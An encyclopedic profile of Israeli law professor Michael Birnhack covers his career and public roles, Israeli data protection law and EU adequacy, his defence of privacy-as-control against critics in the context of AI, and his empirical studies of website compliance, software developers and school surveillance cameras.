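# Michael Birnhack: career and scholarship in privacy, copyright and technology law

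## Education, academic posts and public roles

Michael Birnhack is a professor of law at Tel Aviv University who works on privacy, data protection, copyright and the relation between law and technology. *Prof. Michael Birnhack*, a profile on the site of the university's cyber research centre, treats these fields as parts of one subject, the law of information flows. Free expression law concerns limits on these flows, privacy concerns control over them, and intellectual property concerns trade in them. According to the profile, his work also assumes that law and technology are both social constructs, products of human choices that could have been different. Birnhack's curriculum vitae (2026), dated 25 March, lists five books, four edited volumes and more than eighty articles and book chapters, most of them in Hebrew or English.

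### Education and the Haifa years

Birnhack earned a law degree (LL.B.) at Tel Aviv University in 1996, then a master's degree (LL.M., 1998) and a research doctorate (J.S.D., 2000) at New York University School of Law. The 363-page dissertation, *The Denied Conflict Between Copyright Law and the First Amendment*, concerns the clash between copyright and US constitutional protection of free speech. Diane L. Zimmerman supervised it, and the committee consisted of the legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Liam Murphy and the constitutional scholar Lawrence Sager.

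Birnhack's first academic post was at the University of Haifa. The curriculum vitae dates the lectureship from October 2001, while *Prof. Michael Birnhack*, a profile on the website of Tel Aviv University's Shamgar Center, dates the Haifa years from 2000. The curriculum vitae also lists minor faculty offices at Haifa from October 2000, so Birnhack probably began working there a year before becoming a lecturer. Haifa promoted Birnhack to senior lecturer, with tenure, in July 2004.

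Birnhack founded the Haifa Center for Law and Technology with Niva Elkin-Koren, a scholar of copyright and digital technology, and co-directed it from 2003 to 2007. The two edited a series of short books on questions then new to Israeli law, including online terrorism after September 11, unwanted email and digital privacy. In 2004 they won a three-year grant from the Israel Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research, to study the privacy practices of Israeli websites. Birnhack also received the University of Haifa's award for excellence in teaching every year from 2004 to 2006.

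### Tel Aviv University

Birnhack moved to Tel Aviv University in October 2007 as a tenured senior lecturer. He became an associate professor in December 2010 and a full professor in February 2014. From 2008 to 2011 he was chief editor of the *Tel Aviv University Law Review*, which then ran special issues on the law of democracy and on empirical legal studies (research that observes or measures how law works in practice). He began a two-year sabbatical in September 2010 and spent a year of it at the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London. His longest later visiting posts were at Bocconi University in Milan (2018–2023) and Renmin University of China (2019–2024). In spring 2023 he taught a seminar on law and information technology at Northwestern University.

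Birnhack took on more administrative work from July 2015, when he became founding director of the faculty's S. Horowitz Institute for Intellectual Property, a post he held until July 2021. He also headed an international LL.M. programme from 2015 to 2020 and was associate dean for research from March 2017 to August 2021. The institute's events under him included a round table on intellectual property and artificial intelligence in early 2019 and, some weeks later, an academic tour and discussion on copyright in graffiti. Since 2022 he has been a faculty fellow and board member of the faculty's Chief Justice Meir Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation. Since 2025 he has also headed the LL.M. programme that Tel Aviv runs with Northwestern.

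Birnhack has supervised, alone or jointly, eleven students who completed their doctorates. Their theses covered subjects such as criminal copyright, consent on behalf of minors, and the inheritance of digital remains (the personal data and online accounts people leave when they die). One of them, Omri Rachum-Twaig, later co-authored two books on Israeli privacy law.

Birnhack's main research award is the Zeltner Prize for Excellence in Legal Research, won in the senior category in 2020. The Hebrew book *Private Space* (2010), on privacy, law and technology, won a prize from the Israeli Political Science Association. A paper on the worldwide influence of EU data protection law won the best-paper award at a conference in Prague in 2008. University of Haifa's *Prof. Michael Birnhack* lists six grants from the Israel Science Foundation. The current one, for work on privacy in complex data settings,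 runs until 2029.

### Privacy law in Israel and the European test of adequacy

Most of Birnhack's public work concerns data protection law, which governs how organisations may collect, use, keep and share personal data (information about an identified or identifiable person). Israel's main statute is the Privacy Protection Law of 1981. One part lists acts that infringe privacy when done without the affected person's consent, such as eavesdropping or photographing someone in a private place. People can sue over these acts, which in many cases are also crimes. Another part gives people the right to see and correct data about them held in databases, and requires database owners to keep the data secure.

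Privacy is also a constitutional right in Israel. The country has no single written constitution, but its parliament, the Knesset, passed the Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty in 1992. Section 7 protects a person's privacy, including the home, body, belongings and conversations. The state may limit the right only under a law that, among other conditions, serves a proper purpose and goes no further than necessary. Courts can strike down a statute that fails to meet these conditions.

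Dvash (2021), in *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill (Amendment 14), 2021*, noted that the 1981 statute had received no major amendment since 1996, and that the gap with Europe grew when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Amendment 13, in force since August 2025, reformed the statute. It forbids the processing of unlawfully collected data and empowers the Privacy Protection Authority, the regulator, to impose fines, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language news report *Минюст Израиля опубликовал проект закона о "праве быть забытым"* (2026). Public bodies, and private organisations that handle sensitive data or carry out systematic monitoring, must now appoint a data protection officer to oversee their compliance with data protection law.

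The second stage is a draft Amendment 15, which the Ministry of Justice put out for public comment in December 2026. Consent would have to be clear, informed and voluntary, and people could withdraw it at any time; the present law requires only that it be informed. The draft would add a right to have data deleted, with exceptions including journalism and legal duties, and would expressly extend the law to foreign companies that serve an Israeli audience. It would also let organisations use data without consent on more grounds, including certain legitimate interests of the database owner. Processing data without any lawful ground would become a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

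Pressure for reform has come partly from the EU's adequacy procedure. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, and an adequacy decision lifts the restriction for a particular country. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) defines the decision as the EU's formal finding that the country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. The European Commission examines the country's legislation, its regulator, the remedies available to individuals and the state's access to data. The board of European data protection authorities then gives an opinion, representatives of the member states vote on the draft, and the Commission adopts the decision. After that, a company in Paris can send customer data to Tel Aviv much as it would to Berlin. Without the decision, it would need another legal basis, typically a contract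 with standard clauses that the Commission has approved. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years and can suspend or withdraw it.

Israel has held EU adequacy status since 2011. law.co.il's *EU Adequacy renews for Israel and 10 more countries* (2024) describes the status as benefiting the whole economy, especially the high-tech sector. The European Commission had planned to re-evaluate it in 2020 but postponed the review, first because of the pandemic and then to wait for legislative changes in Israel. In January 2024 it confirmed the status of Israel and ten other countries and territories. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy*, the Commission reasoned that Israel's framework "has been significantly strengthened" since 2011.

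Critics doubted this in April 2024. Statewatch's *EU Israel data agreement rings alarm bells* sets out their objections that the Commission had given too little weight to the dispute over the Israeli Supreme Court's power of judicial review, and that Israeli law still fell well short of the GDPR. The second objection has some force, because the Knesset did not pass Amendment 13 until August 2024, seven months after the renewal. Birnhack reported on the renewal for the newsletter *Privacy Laws & Business* under the headline "A Surprise and A Relief".

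### Public roles

Birnhack sat on Israel's Public Council for the Protection of Privacy from 2004 to 2009 and again in 2015–16, and chaired its legal committee from August 2006 to November 2009. The Minister of Justice appoints the council's members, and the council advises the minister on privacy. Between 2006 and 2008, Birnhack also testified before five Knesset committees on matters including the population registry, police access to communications data, and privacy at work.

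In the same period he served on the Schoffman Committee, which the Ministry of Justice set up under a deputy attorney general, Yehoshua Schoffman, to examine Israel's data protection regime. The dates are 2004 to 2007 in his curriculum vitae and 2005 to 2007 in his profile at Tel Aviv University's Shamgar Center.

The Commission needed an outside account of Israeli law before it could rule on adequacy, so it hired CRID, a Belgian research centre on law and information technology. Birnhack worked on the assessment as a subcontractor in 2006 and again in 2008, while also sitting on Israeli bodies concerned with reforming the law. In February 2007 he and Franck Dumortier published two short pieces in *Privacy Laws & Business*, one on Israel's request for an assessment and one on the changes that would bring its law closer to the EU directive then in force. The Commission ruled in Israel's favour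 in January 2011.

From September 2009 to August 2010, Birnhack was an elected board member of the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, which litigates and campaigns on civil liberties. In 2018 he chaired a committee on the rules under which the Government Press Office issues press cards to journalists. He has reviewed the ethics of research proposals for the European Commission since 2019.

In 2020 he co-founded Privacy Israel, a non-profit organisation that promotes the right to privacy, and gave advice and testimony on Covid-19 tracking. He also helped to start a training course for data protection officers that year, five years before Amendment 13 made the post compulsory for many organisations. Birnhack's curriculum vitae gives 2025 as the end of his directorship of the course, but Tel Aviv University's *קורס ממוני הגנת הפרטיות* (2026), the programme for a 48-hour course from March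 to June 2026, lists him and Rachum-Twaig as academic directors. The Privacy Protection Authority sponsors the course.

The Privacy Clinic, which Birnhack founded at the Tel Aviv law faculty, combines teaching with legal work for the public. According to the University of Haifa profile, it is the first of its kind in Israel. Tel Aviv University's *הקליניקה לפרטיות בפקולטה למשפטים באוניברסיטת תל אביב מסכמת שנה ראשונה של עשייה* (2023), a summary of the clinic's first year, reports that twelve students took part in 2022–23, with Birnhack as academic supervisor and the lawyer Noa Diamond as clinical supervisor. The clinic and other organisations wrote to the attorney general, arguing that the police had no authority to use spyware in investigations. The clinic separately asked the state attorney for a full review of the cases in which spyware had gathered forbidden material. Students also examined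 the transfer of data from the National Insurance Institute to the army, and election apps that collect information about voters. The clinic also demanded an end to bag searches for *hametz*, the leavened food that Jewish law forbids during Passover, after a hospital checked the food brought by a woman with a high-risk pregnancy.

The clinic spent much of its time helping non-profit organisations, which often hold sensitive information about the people they help and lack the staff or money to comply with the law. It called this project Privacy by Design, a term that usually means building privacy protection into a technology during development, but the project also included more ordinary compliance work, such as writing a website's privacy policy or registering a database. The committee that distributes class-action awards granted the clinic NIS 415,000 for 2023 to 2027. It also gave NIS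 755,000 to a related project for civil society organisations that Birnhack runs with the engineer Eran Toch.

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, volunteers in Israel quickly built websites, apps and databases to trace people, raise money or record testimony, often without a lawyer. That month Birnhack founded a network to give free emergency legal advice to non-profit digital projects related to the war. By his count, it brought together 30 practitioners and academics and advised more than 60 initiatives. *Our firm is part of the initial legal aid team during wartime*, a notice from the law firm AYR dated 18 October 2023, describes what appears to be the same network, which offered "legal first aid" in privacy, copyright and internet law to individuals, associations and other non-commercial bodies. The problems it covered included collecting information, publishing victims' stories,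 and dealing with impersonation and incitement. Birnhack and Diamond have since written an article on privacy in documenting the war.

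## The theory of privacy as control and its application to artificial intelligence

Birnhack returns throughout his writing on privacy to the idea that people should decide for themselves whether, when, how and on what conditions to disclose their personal data. The American scholar Alan Westin made this idea, known as privacy-as-control, famous in 1967. Lawmakers put it into effect through fair information practices such as notice, consent, access and correction. It still shapes data protection law in Europe and the United States, but many American scholars have turned against it. In an early abstract of his defence of the idea, Birnhack (2023) remarked that mentioning it makes American conference audiences roll their eyes and European ones nod.

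### Earlier work

Birnhack was already arguing for privacy as control in his Hebrew book *Private Space* (2010). His later work distinguishes three settings for the right to privacy. It is part of tort law between individuals, a constitutional right between citizens and the state, and part of data protection law between consumers and companies.

*Constitutional Privacy* (2023) deals with citizens and the state, and part of it reviews the drafts that preceded Israel's Basic Law of 1992. Birnhack (2026) returns to that history in *Medical Data and Privacy in a Complex Technological Setting*. Earlier drafts had tied privacy mainly to the home and to communication between people. In the 1980s, drafters added protection against searches of the body, while the Supreme Court was hearing cases about forced enemas, a detainee made to drink salt water until he vomited, and emergency surgery on a man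 who had swallowed packets of drugs.

Two articles in English are about a different problem, how to write privacy law for technology that keeps changing. Lawmakers often avoid naming any technology so that a statute will also fit later ones. In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack (2012) argued that such a statute is still written with a particular technology in mind, and that this becomes visible when a new one arrives. He examined the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the forerunner of the GDPR. Supporters praised the directive as technology-neutral, but according to Omer Tene, a privacy scholar who summarised the article, Birnhack found its foundations highly technology-specific, which put its continued relevance in doubt.

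Birnhack examined big medical data in *A Process-based Approach to Informational Privacy* (2019). He described data protection law as regulating each stage of personal data's life in sequence, from creation and collection through processing and transfer to their end, so that the person keeps control. Big data analysis takes data out of their original setting and mixes, matches and mines them in no such order. Applying the law to it "does not work well, to say the least", he wrote, and some of the studies he surveyed ignored the law altogether. This is a difficulty for the theory of privacy as control, since people can hardly control data whose path nobody can trace in advance.

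### The argument for continuous control

Birnhack's main defence of the theory is *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2026), an article in *Jurimetrics*. He concedes that people have little control in practice, especially over companies whose business depends on data. Critics blame the theory itself, arguing that when the law relies on consent, people click without reading and lose control by giving companies permission. Birnhack first answers that consent is only one of several means of control.

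Control also continues after an organisation has collected the data. Birnhack calls this continuous control, and says that the law supports it by creating "data meeting points", where people can reach their data again and make decisions about it. The rights to see and correct records in a database, which Israeli law already grants, fit this description.

The right to deletion in Israel's draft Amendment 15 would do the same. According to NEWSru.co.il, people could demand deletion if the data is no longer needed for its original purpose, if they have withdrawn consent and no other legal ground exists, or if the data was obtained unlawfully. They could also object to further use, and the database owner would then need a legitimate interest to continue. The right would cover links to published information. Owners would have 30 days to answer, or up to 60 if they gave reasons.

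Birnhack explains why control matters by arranging the justifications for privacy in concentric circles, with the individual at the centre, then social interactions, the community and the state. Medical confidentiality, for example, spares a patient embarrassment, lets the patient speak frankly to a doctor, and benefits everyone if people with infectious diseases come forward for treatment.

Birnhack treats control as a middle-level instruction rather than as one of these justifications. All of them support it, and fair information practices carry it out. This is part of his answer to the charge that the theory is individualistic, because the reasons for letting the individual decide include the interests of other people.

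The American scholar Daniel Solove had used Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to describe privacy as many different but related things. Birnhack suggests that control is the family name. He also calls control the common denominator of the justifications for privacy. This is a stronger claim, because things with a family resemblance need not share any single feature.

Control differs from property, though some critics equate the two. Bambauer (2024), in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, treats the law's emphasis on control over "your" data as a property model, and calls consent for each use "utterly impractical in the AI era". Someone who sells a bicycle has no further say over it, but under continuous control, a patient who gives data to a hospital keeps a say in how the hospital uses it.

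### Control and contextual integrity

The main rival theory is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010). It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its context. A diagnosis may pass from a family doctor to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The theory can explain why people keep a privacy interest in a public place, or after telling a secret to someone they trust. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes it as a leading, perhaps the dominant, theory among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

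Birnhack is a friendly critic of contextual integrity. In his 2011 review, he wrote that the book "signals the beginning of a new privacy paradigm", and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, thanked him for urging her forward. In the *Jurimetrics* article, he argues that contextual integrity lacks a normative element, which control can supply. This kind of objection reflects a worry that norms can change for the worse. If every fitness app sold heart-rate data, users might come to expect it, and a theory based on expectations alone would offer no grounds for objecting. Control would still offer grounds, because nobody asked the users for permission.

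Nissenbaum can answer this, because her framework also tests a flow of information against the purposes and values of its context, such as health in medicine. Birnhack therefore needs to show that control is the better test. His case looks strongest where data cross from one context to another, or belong to none. Nissenbaum herself discusses bare GPS coordinates, which appear to have no meaning and so fall outside the norms of contextual integrity. A rule of control can apply to them whenever they relate to an identifiable person.

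### The critics' case

Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI*, reject control as the main aim of privacy law and list Birnhack's then-unpublished manuscript among the defences of control. They contrast the individual control model, which gives people rights over their data and relies on their consent, with the societal structure model, which restricts what organisations may do with data regardless of what individuals choose.

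They argue, in part, that people deal with far too many organisations to read the notices, exercise their rights or judge the risks. In an interview for *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), Woodrow Hartzog adds that the choices are also illusory, because companies design the options. For example, a user cannot ring Google and ask it to track only their Wednesday trips to buy pizza.

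Solove and Hartzog also think that people would give up control even if they had the time and knowledge to use it. They cite a parable from Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man waits at a gate until he dies, although the doorkeeper does nothing to stop him going through. Fiction is weak evidence of how people behave, but they also cite a 2012 experiment by Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein, in which technology meant to give people more control over their information led them to release more of it. This is stronger evidence against Birnhack's view than unread notices are, because the added control itself increased disclosure.

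Rights that people cannot use also shift the blame onto them. A company can point to the choices it offered, and a legislator can point to the rights in the statute. Solove and Hartzog cite research by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen, who found that people often blame themselves when an organisation uses their data in ways they did not expect or want.

The last part of the case concerns artificial intelligence. A model finds patterns in data about millions of people, and an organisation uses those patterns to make a decision about one person. That person's control over their own data does not extend to the other people's data behind the decision. Hartzog gives the example of his relatives, who keep taking DNA tests although he has asked them not to.

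Solove and Hartzog want duties of loyalty like those of a trustee, and outright bans on some uses, rather than more individual rights. They welcome the EU's AI Act because it restricts or prohibits certain uses of AI without relying on individuals to protect themselves. The GDPR contains comparable duties, such as assessing risks before processing data, but they think these are so vague that companies can comply superficially.

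### Birnhack's reply and what it leaves open

Birnhack answers that the critics derive an "ought" from an "is". Consent often fails, but it does not follow that people should have no control. By the same reasoning, a confusing ballot paper is a reason to redesign the ballot, not to give up elections. He would reform consent and strengthen control.

He also thinks that critics underestimate notice. Susser (2019) likewise argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that privacy disclosures are valuable even if consent frameworks are not. For example, a regulator or journalist can compare what a company does with what it announced, even if no customer read the announcement.

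In his article on AI, Birnhack agrees with Solove that people have great difficulty understanding what the technology does to their privacy, but objects that Solove, like other American lawyers, reduces control to consent alone. This objection is only partly fair to the Kafka article. Solove and Hartzog include rights to see, correct and delete data in the individual control model, and argue that people cannot exercise these rights on a large scale either. Continuous control could even add to the burden. Someone who has no time to read 200 privacy notices is unlikely to repeatedly visit 200 data meeting points.

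Zeitouni (2026), in *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, separates three criticisms of privacy as control: that notice and consent fail, that individuals cannot manage their privacy in a digital environment, and that control should not be a central value at all. Birnhack's distinction between control and consent addresses the first, and his circles of justification respond to the third, but his reply leaves the second largely unanswered. Zeitouni defends control on other grounds, citing research on how people need a sense of control for autonomy and selfhood, but she also wants systemic protections.

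The two camps agree more on remedies than on theory. In his article on medical data, Birnhack calls for stricter duties on organisations, effective enforcement and better system design, as well as stronger consent. Hartzog accepts a role for individual choice, provided that people are protected whatever they choose. In *The Case for Control Without Consent in Data Privacy Law* (2024), Bougiakiotis instead proposes abolishing consent and keeping control through data rights. He argues that sharing data harms other people, and that the sharer has no authority to consent on their behalf.

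The remaining problem is inferences about people who never supplied the data, which continuous control can partly address. Once an organisation attaches a prediction to a named person, the prediction is information about that person, who could have a right to see it and contest it. But that person has no say over what others disclosed or whether anyone should build the model. Birnhack can explain why society should care, since his outer circles include the community and the state. Still, a right that each person exercises separately cannot settle what organisations may infer about everyone, so the law needs general limits of the kind Solove and Hartzog propose.

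### What artificial intelligence changes

In his Hebrew article *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Birnhack uses AI as a general name for methods of processing data, including personal data, in which machine learning finds general patterns of behaviour in big data and applies them to a specific person. This definition fits a credit score or a medical forecast more closely than a chatbot, though he also mentions ChatGPT.

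Birnhack begins with the relation between law and technology. He holds that technology has distinctive features, but that people put them there, along with their values. He rejects two common views. One is that technology develops by laws of its own and the law lags behind. The other comes from the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued that the internet needs no separate field of law any more than horses do, because contract, property and tort law already cover both.

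His example is the cookie, the small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Netscape, an early browser company, introduced it to save users from registering again at every visit. Its engineers also wanted to protect privacy by not giving each user a single identifying number across the whole web. They achieved both aims, but the cookie still became a central tool for tracking people online.

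Birnhack then follows personal data through an AI system. Notice and consent are hard to apply when data is collected, as are two other principles of privacy law: data minimisation, which limits collection to what a purpose requires, and purpose limitation, which ties later use to the original purpose. A developer who wants as much data as possible, for uses still unknown, comes into conflict with both.

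Scraping, the automated collection of public information from the web, raises a further problem because the scraper usually has no contact with the people concerned. Users in the United States have brought class actions against several companies, including Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from the web for facial recognition. Platforms have also sued scrapers, but the people whose information was taken have no part in such disputes. Meta sued the Israeli company Bright Data for taking public information from Facebook and Instagram, relying on its own terms of use, and a federal court in California rejected the claim in January 2024.

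At the stage of use, the main problem is what organisations infer and predict about people. Birnhack observes that harm sometimes happens during collection and is no longer visible by the time anyone uses the product. At other times, people notice the harm during use but cannot tell what happened inside the system. Data that identify someone when a developer collects them may also no longer do so when a customer uses the finished technology.

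In the English abstract, Birnhack concludes that privacy laws are "by and large prepared to handle AI challenges". He is more guarded in the Hebrew text, where he writes that advanced privacy laws provide reasonable tools to a considerable extent, but that some issues still need a solution. He also warns that having tools does not ensure their proper use, a problem he has studied among software developers and data protection officers. He adds that Israel still has some way to go.

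Even the guarded version is hard to reconcile with his 2019 finding that data protection law works badly for big data, since AI, by his own definition, uses big data. The two are consistent only if the principles are sound and the problem is in applying them. Birnhack also places one problem above all the others, the imbalance of power between individuals, "information-hungry corporations, and the machine". Solove and Hartzog likewise emphasize power, which they call "the ultimate story", and conclude that the law should restrain the powerful directly.

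### An illustration: two patients and one model

In a hypothetical case, Dana has blood tests at a hospital, which tells her that it will use the results to treat her. Two years later the hospital removes her name and adds her record to 200,000 others to train a model. The model learns that a certain combination of results often precedes kidney failure. Yossi, who has never been to that hospital, then has a blood test at a clinic that uses the model. The model estimates his risk of kidney failure at 30 per cent.

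Dana objects to the training because the hospital has used her data for a new purpose without telling her, and someone might still recognise her from the rest of the record. Continuous control would require the hospital to tell her about the new use and let her refuse. Yossi objects to the prediction because he agreed to a blood test but not to a forecast that an insurer might like to see. Continuous control would let him learn of the forecast, challenge it and decide who else receives it.

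Neither Dana nor Yossi can do much about the model. If Dana refuses, the model will learn almost the same pattern from the other 200,000 records, and Yossi's score will barely change. If she has her record deleted after the training, the model keeps what it has learned. If the model works badly for people of Yossi's background because few of them were among the hospital's patients, a right to correct his data will not help him, since his data are accurate. The hospital, the clinic or a regulator must have a duty to test the model before the clinic relies on it.

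### Current research

Birnhack's current project, *Follow the Data: Privacy Law and Theory for Complex Data Settings*, began in 2024. A complex data setting is one in which many parties of different kinds keep passing data to one another, each under slightly different rules. The Israel Science Foundation's Breakthrough Research Fund granted the project NIS 363,800 a year for five years, according to Birnhack's curriculum vitae.

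Medicine is the first example he has worked out at length, in his 2026 article on medical data. Hospitals and pharmacies hold such data, but so do smartwatch makers, search engines and dating sites. Birnhack argues that risk arises at every stage of the data's life, not only from leaks such as the one from the Israeli dating site Atraf, which exposed information about users' HIV status. Anonymisation does not remove this risk. In his view, AI mainly changes who uses medical data. Researchers and established institutions carried out big data research, whereas AI brings in more commercial companies and makes the tools available to everyone, which weakens legal and ethical checks.

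Birnhack warns against moving straight to a choice between privacy and medical progress. He argues that lawyers should first identify the exact harm, because a precise remedy may serve both. As the legal remedy, he proposes a single concept, continuous control, for all settings where the right to privacy applies.

Birnhack and Omri Rachum-Twaig set out privacy law in two books. *Privacy and Data Protection Law in Israel*, a treatise in English, first came out in 2023, and a second edition followed in 2026. *Informational Privacy*, a 384-page book in Hebrew, also came out in 2026.

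## Studies of privacy rules and surveillance in practice

Birnhack defends a view of privacy as control. Since 2003 he has also studied, mostly with co-authors, whether organisations follow the rules that should give people this control. The studies cover websites, software developers, schools and data protection officers.

### Website compliance

In *Does Law Matter Online?* (2011), Birnhack and Elkin-Koren checked 1,360 active Israeli websites against the Privacy Protection Law of 1981. The law requires anyone who collects personal data for a database to tell people whether they are legally required to supply it, what it will be used for, and who else will receive it and why. Law students examined the sites in 2006, using a detailed questionnaire based on the statute.

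The public group included government bodies, local authorities, schools, universities and licensed internet providers. For the private group, the researchers randomly sampled addresses ending in .co.il, which anyone may register, and .org.il, which non-profit organisations often use. They added the 45 most popular sites in a survey of adults and teenagers, and 118 sites on sensitive matters such as health, dating or money.

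| Type of site | Sites examined | Collected personal data | Gave some notice (share of those collecting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 281 | 81% | 22% |
| Private, .co.il | 726 | 60% | 16% |
| Private, .org.il | 190 | 60% | 19% |
| Most popular | 45 | 93% | 76% |
| Sensitive | 118 | 89% | 56% |

Notices were often incomplete. Only 26% of popular sites and 4% of public sites told users whether they had to supply the data. These are probably shares of the sites that had a notice, although the article also describes them as shares of all sites that collected data. Of the popular sites that collected data, 69% reserved the right to change their privacy policy, so users were agreeing to terms they had not yet seen.

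The researchers also worked with Aladdin Knowledge Systems, a data security company, to test whether the sensitive sites did what they promised. Of the 58% that claimed to keep data secure, the vast majority had no security measures at all. About 90% of the sensitive sites used cookies, but only 24% told users so.

Birnhack and Elkin-Koren concluded that the law played a minor role. Posting a notice cost almost nothing, and omitting one carried little risk because the state hardly enforced the rule. They suggested that large companies complied more because they had lawyers and more to lose in court, or because users wanted reassurance. Over half of the popular, sensitive and .co.il sites included a statement about data security that the law did not require, which supports the explanation that sites were reassuring users. Some sites may also have copied their policies from American ones.

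A count like this can show how common a practice is, but not which of these explanations is right. The students also could not see whether a site kept the data it collected. A site that deleted the data at once had no database and did not have to give notice, though the authors thought this was rare.

The authors considered both leaving privacy to the market and adopting stricter rules on notices, with real enforcement. They recommended a separate enforcement mechanism for public bodies, which had done worst on the content of notices.

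The students collected these figures five years before Israel gained EU adequacy status and nearly two decades before Amendment 13 gave the regulator power to impose fines. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Overview of Amendment No 13* (2024), the reform centred on enforcement and left out the long-awaited changes to people's rights and to the legal grounds for using data. If Birnhack and Elkin-Koren were right about enforcement, compliance should now rise even though the substance of the law has changed little. Repeating their count could test this. Since 2024, one of Birnhack's master's students has been studying how Amendment 13 works in practice.

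### Software developers and privacy by design

Privacy by design moves part of the responsibility for privacy from lawyers to engineers. For example, a system might collect only the data it needs, or delete data automatically after use. Regulators in Europe and North America took up the idea, but it works only if developers understand what regulators want.

Birnhack, the engineer Eran Toch and the information systems scholar Irit Hadar first looked at what engineers learn. In *Privacy Mindset, Technological Mindset* (2014), they examined leading textbooks on data analysis and found that some data uses the books recommended conflicted with privacy principles.

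The three then joined a larger team that interviewed 27 developers who designed the overall structure of software. The results appeared in *Privacy by designers* (Hadar, Hasson and colleagues, 2017). Most of the developers worked in telecommunications or on business systems, and they had 12 years' experience on average. Tomer Hasson conducted the interviews between March 2013 and February 2014.

The team compared the developers' definitions of privacy with the fair information practices. Most developers described privacy as security, meaning the protection of data from hackers and other outsiders. This definition does not cover what a company itself does with the data. About half mentioned limiting the purposes for which data is used, but only a few mentioned consent. Notice, access and data minimisation each came up in one interview, and nobody mentioned a person's right to correct their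 data.

Eleven of the 27 developers interviewed could not recall any privacy solution from their own work. The other 16 described one each. Six were ordinary security measures, and seven relied on company policy, such as rules about who may open a file. Only three, the kind closest to privacy by design, were built into the system's architecture so that even its operators could not break them. Seventeen of the 27 developers said they were not responsible for privacy.

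Hadar and colleagues trace much of this to the "organisational privacy climate", meaning employees' shared sense of how their employer expects them to behave and what it rewards. Ten developers described a climate that supported privacy, often in health care or finance. The other 17 felt pressure to ignore privacy, sometimes against their company's written policy. One said, "We do not delete [data]. Ever," though he also said that his firm ought to erase old business data.

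Another developer recalled that his company had given a customer's call records to the man's wife, who learned from them that he was having an affair. The company wrote a procedure for checking callers' identity only after it was sued. The developer said the procedure was meant to protect the company.

Interviews are good at revealing such reasoning, which a count of websites misses, but they are weaker evidence of what causes behaviour. The team concluded that climate almost entirely determines what developers do, but its only evidence of climate was developers' own accounts of their workplaces. The sample was small and not random. The team also warned that developers probably pay less attention to privacy under deadline pressure than they did in an interview about it.

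They recommended better training and a visible chief privacy officer with real authority. They also noted that the few successes of privacy by design mostly involved governments' own systems or closely regulated industries. Birnhack examined a government case in a 2019 Hebrew article on how the state passes population registry data to political parties.

These interviews, too, predate the GDPR, which made data protection by design a legal duty in the EU in 2018. Later research suggests that the law has become more prominent in developers' work but that old problems remain. *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (2024) summarises interviews by Iwaya and colleagues with 30 practitioners in nine countries, which highlighted the influence of regulation. In a follow-up study without Birnhack, *Understanding developers' privacy and security mindsets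 via climate theory* (2021), Hadar and others found that managers still gave developers confusing signals, many of which implied that privacy was a low priority. For *The Perspective of Agile Software Developers on Data Privacy* (2024), Peixoto, Gorschek and colleagues surveyed 109 practitioners because recent studies had again found that many developers did not know how to build a privacy-friendly system.

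### Cameras in schools

Birnhack and Lotem Perry-Hazan, an education scholar at the University of Haifa, studied security cameras in Israeli schools from several perspectives. They began with the people who decided to install the cameras. For *Privacy, CCTV, and School Surveillance in the Shadow of Imagined Law* (Perry-Hazan and Birnhack, 2016), they interviewed 27 school principals, 11 municipal officials and three managers of security companies between February and July 2014. All 27 schools had cameras or had considered them.

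No specific rule on school cameras existed at the time. The constitutional right to privacy and the 1981 statute applied only in general terms. The privacy regulator's 2012 guidelines on cameras in public places advised extra care where children gather, but they were not binding and gave no further detail. The Ministry of Education issued its first rules on school cameras in May 2015, after the interviews.

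Twenty-two of the schools had cameras, ranging from 1 to 60 per school. School size explained little of this variation. Two schools had 12 cameras each, though one had 1,100 pupils and the other had 93. Most principals made the decision themselves, sometimes with senior teachers. Parents took part in only four cases, and only two principals discussed it with pupils.

About a third of the principals said they had followed the law on school cameras, although no such law existed. Perry-Hazan and Birnhack call this "imagined law". One principal insisted that she had read ministry regulations banning cameras in corridors and toilets. Another was sure the ministry prohibited them in classrooms. A municipal security officer believed the law required her to put cameras in every school, and she did not let parents discuss the matter "because it is a law!"

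Imagined law sometimes protected privacy by keeping cameras out of places where principals already felt cameras did not belong. But principals who thought the law had settled the question saw no reason to discuss it or seek advice, so they never learned of their mistake. Israel's wiretapping law, a real and clear rule, worked better. It forbids recording other people's conversations without permission, and none of the schools' cameras recorded sound.

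The finding was accidental. The researchers had planned to ask how the lack of ministry rules affected principals' decisions, but one of the first interviewees they asked denied that rules were lacking. They dropped the question and waited to see whether others would mention a law unprompted. The later statements are more convincing because the interviewer had not suggested them. Still, a third of 27 principals is nine people, and the researchers did not choose the 27 at random, so the study shows that imagined law exists and how it works, but not how widespread it is.

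A later study, *School Surveillance in Context* (Birnhack and Perry-Hazan, 2020), drew on interviews with 83 pupils aged about 15 to 18 from 39 schools. The pupils' opinions of the cameras depended largely on their opinion of the school, especially on whether pupils and staff trusted each other. They weighed privacy against security in ways that resembled constitutional reasoning, but also drew on their own experience at school.

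Birnhack and Perry-Hazan used these results to question Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, arguing that a context such as a school need not have uniform norms. This is a fair challenge if norms are simply what people in a setting expect. But Nissenbaum also tests norms against the purposes of the context, and those purposes might favour some pupils' expectations over others'.

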